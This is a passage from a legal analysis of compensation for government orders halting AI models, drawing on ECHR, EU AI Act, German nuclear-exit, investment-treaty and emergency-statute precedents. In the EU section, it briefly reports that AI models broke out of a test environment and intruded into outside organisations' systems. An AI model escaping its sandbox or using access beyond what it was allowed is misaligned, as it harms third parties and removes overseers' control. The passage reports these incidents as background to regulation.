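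The Court might find that the second order violated the Convention without considering whether it struck a fair balance, because a law that lets officials act without reasons or review offers no protection against arbitrary decisions. If the ministry said its evidence was secret, it might be able to withhold some details from the developer, but a judge would still need some way to test the decision. If the Court did weigh the burden, the lack of an end date would also count against the state. In *Uzan v. Turkey* (2019), it found a violation where officials had automatically frozen the assets of bank managers' relatives for roughly ten years or more, without evidence that those relatives had taken part in any fraud.

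Payment would help the ministry less than it might expect. Compensation can reduce an excessive burden, but it can't make an unlawful order lawful.

### Emergencies and the pandemic

Article 15 of the Convention lets a state temporarily set aside ("derogate from") some of its obligations in time of war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The state may do only what the situation strictly requires, must respect its other duties under international law, and must notify the Council of Europe. It can derogate from the right to property in Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 (A1P1), though never from the ban on torture.

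The threshold for an emergency is high. In *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961), the Court described an emergency as a crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. A model that was helping attackers shut down a country's power grid would probably meet this standard, but a worrying laboratory result probably wouldn't. A state doesn't have to wait for the disaster to happen, though, and the Court usually defers to a government's view that an emergency exists.

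The Court reviews a government's response to an emergency more strictly than its claim that an emergency exists. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain derogated from the Convention so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the Court accepted that there was an emergency but found the measure disproportionate, because British citizens posed a similar threat and remained free. The case concerned liberty, which judges protect more strictly than property. Even so, a government that derogated to halt one developer's model would have to explain why it left equally capable models alone.

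Derogation may not be worthwhile for a halt order, because A1P1 already allows severe restrictions without compensation. Ten states notified derogations during the COVID-19 pandemic, while most others closed businesses without one. Derogating under Article 15 would help a government most if it wanted to seize computers or weights without paying for them. The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, for example, allows emergency regulations to confiscate property without compensation, which would be difficult to defend under the ordinary rules.

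The pandemic also influenced how the European Court of Human Rights applied the ordinary test. *UAB Profarma and UAB Bona Diagnosis v. Lithuania* (2025) concerned a procurement contract that the Lithuanian courts annulled. The Court noted their finding that the companies had acted in bad faith and tried to exploit the emergency for excessive profit. A developer that hid a dangerous test result until after launch could expect similar treatment. The case is much less relevant to a company that officials close through no fault of its own.

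### Who can apply, and for how much?

Any company can apply to the European Court of Human Rights if a member state has interfered with its possessions, wherever the company is based. The American brewer Anheuser-Busch brought a case against Portugal over a trade mark, and the J. Paul Getty Trust, which runs a museum in California, brought one against Italy over an ancient statue. Both lost for reasons unrelated to their nationality. A company must first use the remedies available under national law, then apply within four months of the final decision.

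Shareholders usually can't claim for harm to their company. The Court makes exceptions when the company is very small or family-owned, or when it cannot apply to the Court itself, for example because a state-appointed administrator controls it and refuses to act. The second exception could matter if a government took over an AI developer and replaced its directors, because the new board would probably not sue the government.

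An owner who wins doesn't automatically receive money. Under Article 41, the Court awards "just satisfaction" if it thinks this is necessary and national law only partly repairs the harm. The award is meant to compensate the owner, not to punish the state. After an unlawful expropriation, the Court may award the property's market value on the day of the taking, adjusted for inflation, plus interest.

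Business losses are harder to prove, and awards are often modest. The Vékonys received €15,000, plus €6,000 for legal costs, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Vekony v. Hungary*. In *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012), a company with a national television licence waited almost ten years for the frequencies it needed to broadcast. It received a lump sum of €10 million, far less than it had asked for. The largest award, about €1.87 billion in 2014, went to shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos over tax penalties and their enforcement, but Russia has not paid it.

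The process is also so slow that an AI model would be obsolete several times over before it ended. Megadat lost its licences in 2003 and applied to Strasbourg in 2004. IPN's *ECHR finds Moldova guilty of discriminating company* reports that, according to a company representative, Megadat had been worth between $8.4 million and $14.15 million. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation in 2008 but left compensation for a separate judgment, *Megadat.com SRL v. Moldova* (2011).

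The developer in the second invented order might therefore win but receive little compensation. If the ministry could have lawfully withdrawn the model by giving reasons and allowing a hearing, the Court may refuse to guess whether a fair procedure would have prevented the withdrawal. The developer would have a stronger claim to compensation with evidence like Megadat's, which suggested that officials had no good reason to act.

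### How this differs from US law

Neither US takings law nor the Convention would normally require a government to compensate a developer for a short, well-reasoned halt. But in the US, a developer that proves the Commerce Department lacked authority to issue an order may defeat its own claim for compensation. The same proof would usually establish a violation at the European Court of Human Rights, and the developer could then seek compensation from that court. European judges also consider whether an order was arbitrary or needlessly harsh, questions that *Lingle* largely excludes from the US test for a taking.

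American law compensates owners more fully once they have proved a taking, because under *Lithgow* a European state can sometimes pay much less than market value. A developer whose weights a government seized would probably prefer the Fifth Amendment, while one whose model a government switched off without explanation would have a better chance under A1P1. But A1P1 is a minimum, and national constitutions can protect owners more, as Germany's did for the owners of nuclear power stations.

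## What do EU law, national constitutions and investment treaties add?

A developer can't complain to the Strasbourg court about an order from the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, because the EU has never joined the Convention. The developer has to use the EU's courts in Luxembourg instead. A developer challenging a national government may have better options than A1P1, because some countries' laws are more generous to owners and some foreign investors can take a government to arbitration under a treaty.

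### The Commission's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many tasks. The European Commission may request that a developer restrict sales of such a model, withdraw it or recall it, according to the Commission's official copy of *Article 93*. It has had this power since 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, prefers to start with technical talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Office may also open a formal "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

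Article 93 sets a stricter condition for a mild measure than for a withdrawal. Before asking a developer to reduce a risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about large-scale harm in the EU. A withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". A developer would surely argue that a withdrawal can't be necessary until the Commission has considered a milder measure.

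A request to withdraw a model is in practice a halt order, because *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer that ignores it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) introduced a faster procedure, which lets the European Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act. The developer gets access to the Commission's file and at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, but only once the Commission is considering a fine. A recital to the Act, reproduced by Springlex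 (2024), adds the procedural rights in EU product safety law. Those rules normally give a company ten working days to respond before officials act, but officials can skip this step in an emergency.

Neither Article 93 nor the July regulation provides for compensation or mentions stopping a training run or deleting weights. The Act also exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market.

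That exemption complicates the Commission's first inquiries. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. By September, the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, which the AI Office found insufficient. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, since both happened during testing.

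*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies and had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. None of these reports mentions a request to withdraw a model.

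### Lawful EU orders

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the Commission. Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business, and Article 17 protects property, including intellectual property. Article 17 allows the authorities to deprive people of possessions only in the public interest and "subject to fair compensation being paid in good time", whereas A1P1 doesn't mention payment. But Article 17 also lets the law regulate the use of property without requiring compensation. EU judges generally give Charter rights at least the same meaning as the matching Convention rights, so they would probably treat the withdrawal of a model as a control of use.

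The EU's Court of Justice has refused compensation even where officials had property destroyed. Under EU disease rules, the British authorities made two Scottish fish farms, Booker and Hydro Seafood, kill their young fish and sell the rest early. Hydro Seafood put its losses at £14 million. The Court's *No automatic compensation for fish farmers* (2003) summarises the ruling, *Booker Aquaculture*. The EU may restrict property rights in the general interest, unless the restriction is a "disproportionate and intolerable interference" that damages the very substance of the right.

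The Court of Justice found no such interference. The slaughter was urgent, the farmers kept their farms and could restock them, and disease is a normal risk of raising animals. Sick fish had no market value, and nobody could say what the others were worth, because they might fall ill too. A government could similarly argue that the developer of a dangerous model keeps its data centres and can train a replacement, and that the model's value depends on how serious the danger turns out to be. The developer's best reply is that infected fish are a proven hazard, while experts often disagree about what a model can do. It could add that replacing a frontier model costs far more than buying young salmon.

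A second case ruled out most claims for losses from lawful legislation. After the EU broke world trade rules on bananas, the United States retaliated with extra duties on unrelated European goods. Two Italian companies sued the EU over the duties. The battery maker FIAMM sought €10.8 million and the spectacle-case maker Fedon sought €2.3 million, according to ASIL's *European Court rejects damages claim from innocent bystanders*. A lower court had rejected their claims but accepted that the EU might owe compensation for a lawful act that caused unusual and special damage.

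The Court of Justice disagreed with that principle in *FIAMM* (2008). It reasoned that national legal systems all require payment for unlawful acts but have no common rule about lawful ones, particularly legislation. The Court's *The Community cannot be called upon to make good damage* (2008) describes an exception for laws that intolerably damage the substance of property or of the freedom to trade, perhaps because they provide no compensation. The Court also held that a market share isn't property, since it is only a "momentary economic position". A developer's lead over its rivals would probably fit the same description. The developer could argue that withdrawing one model is an administrative decision, not legislation, and that *FIAMM* leaves some doubt about such decisions, but this would be a weak basis for a large claim.

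### Unlawful EU orders

If the Commission broke the law, the developer can ask the EU courts to cancel the order, normally within about two months, and can sue for damages within five years. The leading case on damages concerned Bergasol, a sun oil made with bergamot essence. The essence contained a molecule that scientists suspected of causing cancer, though they disagreed about whether it was dangerous in a sun oil with filters. In 1995 the Commission set a very low limit for such molecules, and the manufacturer, Bergaderm, went into liquidation the same year. The company and its chief executive together claimed more than 300 million French francs.

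They lost. The Court of Justice's *Laboratoires pharmaceutiques Bergaderm and Goupil v Commission* (2000) sets out the conditions for damages:

- the EU broke a rule intended to give rights to individuals
- the breach was "sufficiently serious"
- the breach directly caused the loss.

A breach is sufficiently serious if the institution "manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits on its discretion". When an institution has little or no discretion, breaking the rule may be enough. Article 93 gives the Commission plenty of discretion, so a developer would struggle to get damages by showing that officials had misjudged a model's danger.

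The case most like an AI withdrawal involved a slimming drug. In 2000 the Commission ordered EU countries to withdraw medicines containing amfepramone, and Germany took a product made by the German company Artegodan off the market. The EU courts cancelled the order because the Commission had no power to issue it, and the drug went back on sale in November 2003. Artegodan sought about €1.65 million in compensation but got nothing. The lower court held that the rules dividing powers between the Commission and national authorities exist to organise government and don't give rights to companies. It found that the Commission had also broken the rules on when a medicine may be withdrawn, but didn't consider that breach serious enough to require compensation. The Court of Justice dismissed Artegodan's appeal in *Artegodan GmbH v European Commission* (2012).

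A developer could face the same problem over interim measures. The Commission based its July 2026 regulation on powers to settle the details of evaluations and fining proceedings, and neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures. A court might conclude that the Commission had given itself a power the Act doesn't contain. But in *Vreugdenhil v Commission* (1992), the Court of Justice held that the division of powers among the EU's institutions doesn't exist to protect individuals either. The developer might therefore get its model back on the market but receive no compensation for the months it lost.

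Claims based on procedural mistakes have slightly better prospects, because officials have less discretion about whether to hear a company. When the Commission blocked a merger between Schneider Electric and Legrand in 2001, it hadn't properly told Schneider about one of its objections. The courts held that this was a sufficiently serious breach. Schneider had claimed about €1.66 billion, but in 2009 the Court of Justice limited compensation to certain costs of the reopened investigation, because a fair hearing wouldn't necessarily have saved the merger.

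### A French cream substitute

French law is more generous than *FIAMM*. In 1934 France banned the sale of cream substitutes to protect its dairy farmers. The company La Fleurette had to stop making one called Gradine, a mixture of milk, groundnut oil and egg yolk. In 1938 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, awarded the company compensation even though the ban was lawful. The product wasn't dangerous, nothing in the law ruled out payment, and the judges saw no reason why one company should bear a burden imposed for everyone's benefit.

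A French developer such as Mistral could cite *La Fleurette* if parliament stopped its models to save electricity or protect jobs. The case would help much less against a safety ban, since the harmlessness of Gradine was central to the decision. Parliament could also exclude compensation in the text of the law.

### The German nuclear exit

Germany's nuclear phase-out is the most fully documented modern case of a state closing a lawful industry for safety reasons. In 2002, after negotiating with the power companies, Germany set a quota for the electricity each plant could still generate, based on about 32 years of operation. Companies could transfer these quotas between plants. In late 2010, a new government raised the quotas by enough to keep the plants running for an average of 12 more years.

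Within days of the Fukushima disaster, which began on 11 March 2011, the German government ordered the oldest reactors to stop for three months. That summer parliament cancelled the 2010 extension and, for the first time, set a final closing date for every plant. Eight of the 17 reactors never restarted. The rest were to close in stages by the end of 2022, though an energy crisis kept the last three running until April 2023.

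E.ON, RWE and Swedish state-owned Vattenfall challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court. On 6 December 2016, the court upheld most of the nuclear exit. It held that the law was not an expropriation, because under German constitutional law an expropriation requires the state to acquire property for itself or someone else. The law only limited how the companies could use their plants. Such a limit normally requires no compensation, but it must be proportionate, treat owners equally and respect their legitimate reliance on earlier law. Compensation can sometimes make an otherwise disproportionate limit lawful.

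The court awarded the companies nothing for the extra years granted in 2010 because it considered them a political gift that the companies had done nothing to earn. It also gave parliament wide freedom over a high-risk technology, so parliament could respond to the public's changed view of nuclear risk after Fukushima even though the accident had revealed no new danger in German reactors.

The court found two faults. First, the fixed closing dates prevented Vattenfall and RWE from generating all the electricity that the 2002 law had promised them, while their competitors could use up nearly all of their quotas. Part of RWE's quota was especially well protected because RWE had received it for dropping a lawsuit over another closed plant. The second fault concerned money that companies had spent on their plants between 28 October 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011,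 when the government suspended it. Parliament had encouraged that spending, so it couldn't make the investments worthless a few months later without offering anything in return.

Parliament had until June 2018 to correct these faults, and its first attempt failed. The 2018 law made companies try to sell their unused quotas before they could claim payment, without knowing what terms they would have to accept. In September 2020, the constitutional court called this unreasonable and found that the law had never taken effect, because it depended on a formal approval from the European Commission that never came.

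In March 2021 the government settled with all four nuclear companies for about €2.43 billion.

| Company | Payment | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million | Electricity it could no longer generate |
| RWE | €880 million | Mostly electricity, plus some wasted investment |
| EnBW | €80 million | Wasted investment |
| E.ON | €42.5 million | Wasted investment |

E.ON had put its own losses at more than €8 billion.

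The companies did even worse over the initial three-month shutdown, the part most like the June 2026 order. A court in Hesse ruled that the shutdown order for RWE's Biblis plant was unlawful, partly because officials hadn't heard from the company first. But E.ON and EnBW, which sought about €380 million and €261 million, lost their damages claims in 2016 because they had obeyed the orders without challenging them in court. German law doesn't compensate people for losses they could have avoided by suing in time. An AI developer that receives a halt order in Germany should therefore challenge it at once, even if it hopes to negotiate.

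### From reactors to models

An AI developer could use the German judgment if a government had made it a specific promise. Suppose a law licenses a model for five years, the developer spends €200 million on a data centre to serve it, and parliament cancels the licence four months later. That spending would resemble the investments that Germany had to compensate. The developer would have a much weaker claim if, like most developers today, it had built the model before any law prohibited it.

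The judgment would also help a government that acted on public alarm. After a serious AI accident abroad, the German parliament could argue that it may reassess the whole technology without proving that a particular German model is dangerous. The developer could answer that the power companies had up to 11 years to close their plants and that the court took that transition time into account. A ban that took effect the same evening would be harder to justify as proportionate.

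Constitutional protection can also depend on a company's nationality. The property right in Germany's Basic Law covers German companies, and the constitutional court has extended it to companies from elsewhere in the EU. An American developer couldn't invoke it directly. Its German or Irish subsidiary could, but if the parent holds the model weights, the subsidiary may own little more than customer contracts.

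### Investment treaties

Vattenfall also sought payment under the Energy Charter Treaty, an agreement that protects foreign investment in energy. In 2012 it began an arbitration against Germany and demanded about €4.7 billion. Thousands of investment treaties similarly let foreign investors bring claims against host governments before a panel of arbitrators, usually three. The arbitrators can award damages but rarely order a government to change its laws.

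Most investment treaties require compensation for expropriation, including indirect expropriation, where a measure destroys nearly all of an investment's value but leaves the investor with formal ownership. They also promise "fair and equitable treatment", which arbitrators often read as protection against arbitrary decisions, unfair procedures and broken assurances. A claim under this standard could suit a halted developer better than an expropriation claim, because it doesn't require a near-total loss.

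Governments answer with the police powers defence, which holds that genuine, non-discriminatory and proportionate regulation in the public interest isn't expropriation. The best-known example is *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016). Uruguay had required health warnings to cover 80% of cigarette packs, and it had allowed only one variety of each brand so that smokers wouldn't think "light" cigarettes were safer. The local Philip Morris company had to drop seven of its 13 varieties, and the group claimed about $22 million under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay.

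The tribunal rejected the claim. It found that the rules had not expropriated the business, which still had substantial value, and that they were in any case a valid use of police powers. On fair treatment, the majority thought that a tobacco company could only have expected rules to get stricter over time, and that Uruguay could rely on international evidence instead of doing its own studies. One arbitrator, Gary Born, dissented over the one-variety rule, which he thought arbitrary because officials had adopted it with almost no analysis.

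An AI developer would argue that its case is different, because scientists had agreed for decades that smoking kills and Uruguay's rules applied to every brand. An order that names one developer and cites evidence nobody else has seen looks more like the measure in *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003). Mexico had refused to renew a Spanish company's permit for a hazardous waste site, mainly because of local protests. The arbitrators found no real danger to health, called the refusal an expropriation and awarded about $5.5 million.

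Arbitrators never decided whether the nuclear exit broke the Energy Charter Treaty, because Vattenfall dropped its nine-year-old case as part of the 2021 settlement. In *Achmea* (2018) and *Komstroy* (2021), the Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow investors from one member state to use this kind of arbitration against another member state.

### Which AI investors have a treaty?

Investment treaties protect foreign investors, so Anthropic, an American company, couldn't have used one against the June 2026 order. In other cases, coverage depends on the investor's nationality and which government acts.

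| Investor | Government | Treaty position |
|---|---|---|
| American developer | United States | None |
| American developer with an Irish subsidiary | Ireland | None |
| American developer with a data centre in Poland | Poland | Probably covered by a 1990 treaty |
| French developer | Germany | EU law bars arbitration |
| Chinese developer with a data centre in Germany | Germany | Probably covered by a 2003 treaty |
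| South Korean shareholder in an American developer | United States | Covered, with a security exception |

A Chinese developer can have better protection in Germany than an American one, because Germany has a modern investment treaty with China but not with the United States. To claim under a treaty, a developer usually needs an investment inside the country, such as a subsidiary or a data centre, and selling access to a model from servers abroad may not be enough. A claim is harder if the European Commission orders the model's withdrawal, because the EU isn't a party to the member states' older treaties and a member state such as Poland could argue that the order wasn't its own.

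The South Korean company SK Telecom bought a stake in Anthropic in 2023, and the trade agreement between the United States and South Korea allows investor claims. But the agreement exempts measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security, and if the government invokes that exception, the arbitrators must accept it. The United States also argues that minority shareholders can't claim under such agreements for losses suffered by the company itself.

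A developer that moves its ownership to a country with a better treaty may be unable to use that treaty if the dispute was already foreseeable. Philip Morris put its Australian business under a Hong Kong company before challenging Australia's plain packaging law. In 2015 the arbitrators refused to hear the case because the group had reorganised when the dispute was already foreseeable. After the events of June 2026, an AI developer would find it hard to argue that it hadn't foreseen a halt order.

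## How have emergency statutes dealt with compensation?

A developer doesn't have to prove a taking if the law behind the halt order already entitles it to payment. Legislatures have written such entitlements for radio stations, nuclear plants, hotels and secret inventions, and most follow a rough pattern. The government pays when it uses or acquires property, sometimes pays when it destroys property, and seldom pays when it only forbids an activity. This pattern is unfavorable to AI companies because a typical halt order only forbids an activity, though a few statutes do pay people for obeying a ban.

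### Closing a station or running it

Section 706 of the US Communications Act of 1934, now in Title 47 of the U.S. Code, gives the president emergency powers over radio and wire communications. In a war, a public disaster or another national emergency, the president may close a radio station and remove its equipment, or let a government department use or control the station. Congress extended these powers to wire communications in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The president may use the wire powers only when the United States is at war or under threat of war, and they end within six months after the war or threat ends.

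An owner whose station the president closed would probably get nothing under section 706 itself. The phrase "upon just compensation to the owners" directly follows the power to use or control a station, and the subsection on payment covers only "such use or control". The wire provision is slightly better for owners because it has a comma before that phrase. The U.S. Congress' *Powers of President*, a report on the 1942 extension, has the same comma. A lawyer could argue that the comma extends the phrase to closures, but would still have to explain why the payment subsection leaves them out.

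When the government does use a station, the president decides what it owes and asks Congress for the money. Owners who think the figure is too low receive 75% of it and can sue under the Tucker Act for the rest of what they believe they are owed. If the president offered $100 million and the owner wanted $160 million, the owner would get $75 million at once and could sue for another $85 million.

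It is unclear whether a data centre that serves a chatbot over the internet counts as a "facility or station for wire communication". If it does, the president could close it during a threat of war without owing compensation under section 706, but the government would have to pay if the Army ran it instead. The owner of a closed data centre could still bring an ordinary takings claim, with the usual difficulties.

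The Atomic Energy Act separates the two cases more clearly. Once Congress declares a war or national emergency, section 108, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, allows the federal nuclear regulator to suspend any licence, recapture "special nuclear material" (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or order a licensed plant to operate. The government must pay just compensation for damage caused by recapturing material or operating a plant. The section doesn't mention payment for a suspended licence. The omission looks deliberate, because all three powers appear in one short section. A matching regulation, the eCFR's *Suspension and operation in war or national emergency*, lists the same powers and also limits payment to recapture and operation.

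Under the U.S. Code, the regulator sets the amount, except for land, and an owner who disagrees can again take 75% of it and sue for more. A company with a suspended licence would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment, but American courts usually don't treat a revocable licence as property.

Section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act would be easy to adapt to AI. Officials could suspend a developer's licence to run a model, take the model's weights, or make the developer run the model for national defence. If Congress copied the Act's payment rule, the developer would be compensated for the loss of its weights and for running the model under orders, but not for a licence suspension, which is the ordinary halt order.

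A similar rule covers hydroelectric dams. Under the U.S. Code (2015), the government may take possession of a licensed power project when national safety demands it, for example to make explosives, but must later return the project and pay fair compensation for its use. The rule covers possession, so it wouldn't help an owner who was only ordered to stop generating.

Governments have practical reasons for paying only for use. When the Army borrows a building, it gets something of value, and rents for other buildings provide a rough guide to the price. When officials close a business, the treasury gains nothing it could use to pay the owner, and the loss depends on sales that never happened. But the owner may lose just as much either way, as Justice Harlan objected in *Central Eureka*, a case about gold mines.

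### Laws that pay for obeying a ban

The Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1985) goes furthest. It requires a minister to award "reasonable compensation" to anyone who suffers loss, injury or damage because of "any thing done, or purported to be done" under the act's emergency powers. The wording doesn't distinguish between using someone's property and forbidding them to use it. If Canada halted a model under this act, the developer wouldn't have to show that the government had taken anything to get compensation.

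Because the Canadian act includes the word "purported", a developer could claim compensation even if the order turned out to be beyond the government's powers. In the United States, a developer may lose its takings claim by proving that officials acted without authority. The Canadian act also covers "any person", so a software company that lost access to a halted model could apply alongside the developer. In the United States, such a customer's claim would probably fail under *Omnia*.

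But Canada's promise of compensation applies only to measures taken under a declared emergency, so it wouldn't cover a halt under ordinary export rules. The cabinet can also make regulations that set who is eligible, how to measure losses and the maximum payment. It can give some groups priority or pay everyone only a proportion of their claims. A government facing a bill of several billion dollars from one AI company would have a strong reason to set a cap.

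A dissatisfied claimant has three months to appeal to an assessor, who is a judge of the Federal Court. The assessor can award more than the cap, so the cap is less restrictive than it first appears. The money comes from the government's general fund, the Consolidated Revenue Fund, according to the Government of Canada.

Claimants must sign away any right to sue the government over the same measures before they can collect. The act protects individual officials who acted in good faith but leaves the government open to lawsuits. A developer would therefore have to choose between a fairly certain payment of unknown size and a lawsuit that might bring more money or none.

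The United States has a narrower law of this kind, the Invention Secrecy Act. It requires the head of the patent office to order an inventor to keep an invention secret when a government agency with a property interest in the invention thinks publication might harm national security. Similar orders can cover inventions in which the government has no property interest. The office withholds the patent while the order lasts. An order issued during a national emergency stays in force until six months after the emergency ends, unless the agency agrees to lift it sooner.

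Section 183 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code lets an inventor under a secrecy order claim compensation "for the damage caused by the order of secrecy", for the government's use of the invention, or for both. The government may therefore owe money even if it never uses the invention, which makes this the clearest American example of a statute that requires compensation for a prohibition alone.

Collecting the money is harder. The inventor can apply only after the patent office has confirmed that it would otherwise grant the patent. The agency that asked for secrecy then decides what the claim is worth. If the two sides can't settle, the agency may pay up to 75% of the amount it considers fair, or nothing, whereas section 706 entitles an owner who disagrees to the full 75%. The U.S. Code allows the inventor to sue for more. An inventor who breaks the secrecy order by publishing can lose every claim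 against the government.

Claimants must also prove actual damage, which is difficult for someone who couldn't show the invention to a customer or an investor. A halted AI developer would have better evidence, because it could compare its sales before and after the order.

Congress probably had a particular reason to be generous to inventors. Inventors must describe their inventions in full to get a patent, and fewer would apply if the government could silence them without compensating them. AI developers usually protect their weights through secrecy instead of patents. The act would help only a company that had applied for a patent, for example on a new method of breaking codes.

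Part I of Britain's Transport Act 2000, which covers air traffic, contains another exception. It entitles anyone except the Civil Aviation Authority, the industry's regulator, to compensation for "direct injury or loss" suffered by obeying certain government directions. Claimants don't have to show that the government took over their property. A similar clause in an AI law would probably cover sales that a developer lost while its model was off, but the word "direct" might exclude later losses from customers who never came back.

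### Statutes that are silent

Neither the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies most American sanctions, nor the Export Control Reform Act provides for compensation. A company can still bring a takings claim, because the Fifth Amendment applies even when a statute doesn't mention compensation. But the company must prove that the government took something and calculate its loss without guidance from either statute.

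Title II of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry, used to allow the government to requisition property in return for just compensation. Congress let that title lapse decades ago. The act's remaining powers, some of which Congress has to renew periodically, are mostly for getting companies to produce things. Officials can make a company fill government orders before private ones, offer it loans, or promise future purchases. The government pays for what it buys.

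None of this compensates a company for stopping. The act lets officials allocate scarce resources, so they might even give a defence project the chips a developer needed for a training run. The developer might then have to stop training without receiving a halt order.

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act shields a company from damages when obeying an order makes it break another contract. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act similarly protects people who comply in good faith, and section 706 of the Communications Act protects carriers from liability for giving priority to the government's messages in wartime.

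This kind of protection would be useful to a halted developer, because customers may sue it for failing to supply the model. It also costs the treasury nothing. But a business that built its software on the model would have no claim for its losses against the developer and, under *Omnia*, probably none against the government.

### A hotel on the Thames

Most of the British history concerns cases where no statute clearly settled whether compensation was due. In May 1916 the War Office took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London to house staff of the Royal Flying Corps. The hotel was in receivership, and the receiver protested but told the guests to leave and handed over the building. The company later claimed about £13,520 for the first nine months.

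The government offered to pay whatever a special commission thought reasonable for "direct and substantial loss", but insisted that this would be a favour and that the company had no legal right to any money. Its lawyers argued that the royal prerogative, the powers that the Crown holds without an act of Parliament, included a power to take property in wartime without paying.

In May 1920 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the hotel. Lord Dunedin's speech in *The Attorney-General and De Keyser's Royal Hotel, Limited* (1920) discusses a search of centuries of records made for the case. The researchers found that the Crown had bargained for the land it needed for defence before 1708, and had relied on statutes that provided for payment after that. They found no example of the Crown taking land under the prerogative and refusing to pay. Dunedin didn't think this custom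 alone created a duty to pay, because the Crown might have been paying out of generosity.

The House of Lords decided Attorney-General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel (1920) on the basis of statute. The Defence Act 1842 let the Crown take land, even temporarily, but required it to compensate the owner. Lord Dunedin held that once a statute authorises what the Crown could otherwise do under the royal prerogative, the Crown must use the statute and accept its conditions, because those conditions would be pointless if the Crown could avoid them.

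The government also argued that the duty to pay was one of the "restrictions" on taking land under the older acts, which a wartime law of 1914 had allowed it to suspend. Dunedin accepted that the 1914 law removed requirements such as giving notice, but he didn't think a duty to pay was a restriction on taking. He also pointed out that even if the country's safety depended on getting the building quickly, it didn't require leaving the owner unpaid.

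That last point would help a halted developer in Britain. A minister may need to switch off a model within hours, but the treasury can pay months later, so urgency does not justify refusing compensation that a statute already requires. The rest of the decision is less helpful, because it only stops ministers from using the prerogative to avoid a statute. Parliament can still pass a law that allows a halt without compensation.

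### The price list of 1939

Parliament set the compensation terms for the next war in the *Compensation (Defence) Act 1939*, passed on 1 September, two days before Britain declared war on Germany. The act required payment when the government took possession of land, requisitioned or acquired other property, or did work on someone's land. It applied even if officials relied on the prerogative, so the government couldn't argue again, as it had about the hotel, that the prerogative let it take property without paying.

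The act set out a formula for each kind of property:

- for land, the rent that a tenant would have paid just before the government moved in, plus the cost of repairing damage
- for ships, vehicles and aircraft, the normal cost of hiring them, plus repairs
- for goods, the price that the owner could have expected in an ordinary sale.

For vehicles, ships and goods, the government ignored any rise in value "due to the emergency". If a merchant's blankets were worth £1 each before the crisis and £3 after the emergency raised demand, the merchant received £1 each. Under a modern law with the same rule, an AI company whose chips were requisitioned during a shortage caused by the emergency would not be compensated for the resulting rise in their price. For goods that the owner had made for sale, the payment also couldn't exceed the reasonable cost of production plus a reasonable profit.

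Owners normally had six months to give notice of a claim. If they and the government couldn't agree on an amount, a tribunal decided. Disputes about ships went to a special tribunal of two lawyers and an accountant or insurance expert. Unpaid sums earned interest of up to 5% a year.

The act provided compensation for some destruction. A 1945 amendment made clear that "work" on land included demolishing things or making them useless, but owners received money only if the land's annual value fell. Parliament excluded work done to stop war damage from spreading, such as pulling down a wall beside a burning building. American courts make a similar exception for firefighting.

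The act provided no compensation to businesses that the government only ordered to stop trading. A factory owner received rent if the Army moved into the building, but could claim nothing under this act if officials banned the factory's product without taking over the building.

### Burmah Oil

In the spring of 1942, as Japanese forces advanced through the British colony of Burma, the British commander ordered the destruction of oil installations near Rangoon so that the enemy couldn't use them. According to a summary of *Burmah Oil Company (Burma Trading) Limited v Lord Advocate*, the demolition took place the day before the Japanese entered the city. The owners couldn't claim compensation under the 1939 act because it didn't extend to Burma.

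The owners sought payment for more than 20 years. Hansard's *War Damage Bill* records the account of their efforts that Niall MacDermot, a Treasury minister, gave the House of Commons in 1965. A commission set up after the war registered claims worth £165 million for damage in Burma. Burma soon became independent, and its new government refused to pay. Britain then gave the companies about £10 million, of which £4.75 million went to Burmah Oil, but called the money help with rebuilding rather than compensation.

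Britain didn't ask the companies to give up their legal claims in return, partly because they were still suing in Burma. The Burmese courts rejected the companies' claims in 1960, and they sued again in Scotland the following year. The British government warned them in writing that if they won, it would ask Parliament to change the law. Canada's Emergencies Act avoids this kind of later lawsuit by requiring every claimant to sign a release.

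They won in April 1964, when the House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that the Crown had used a prerogative power that required it to pay compensation. The judges distinguished this planned demolition from damage during a battle, for which nobody could claim. Twelve years earlier, the US Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in *Caltex* on very similar facts.

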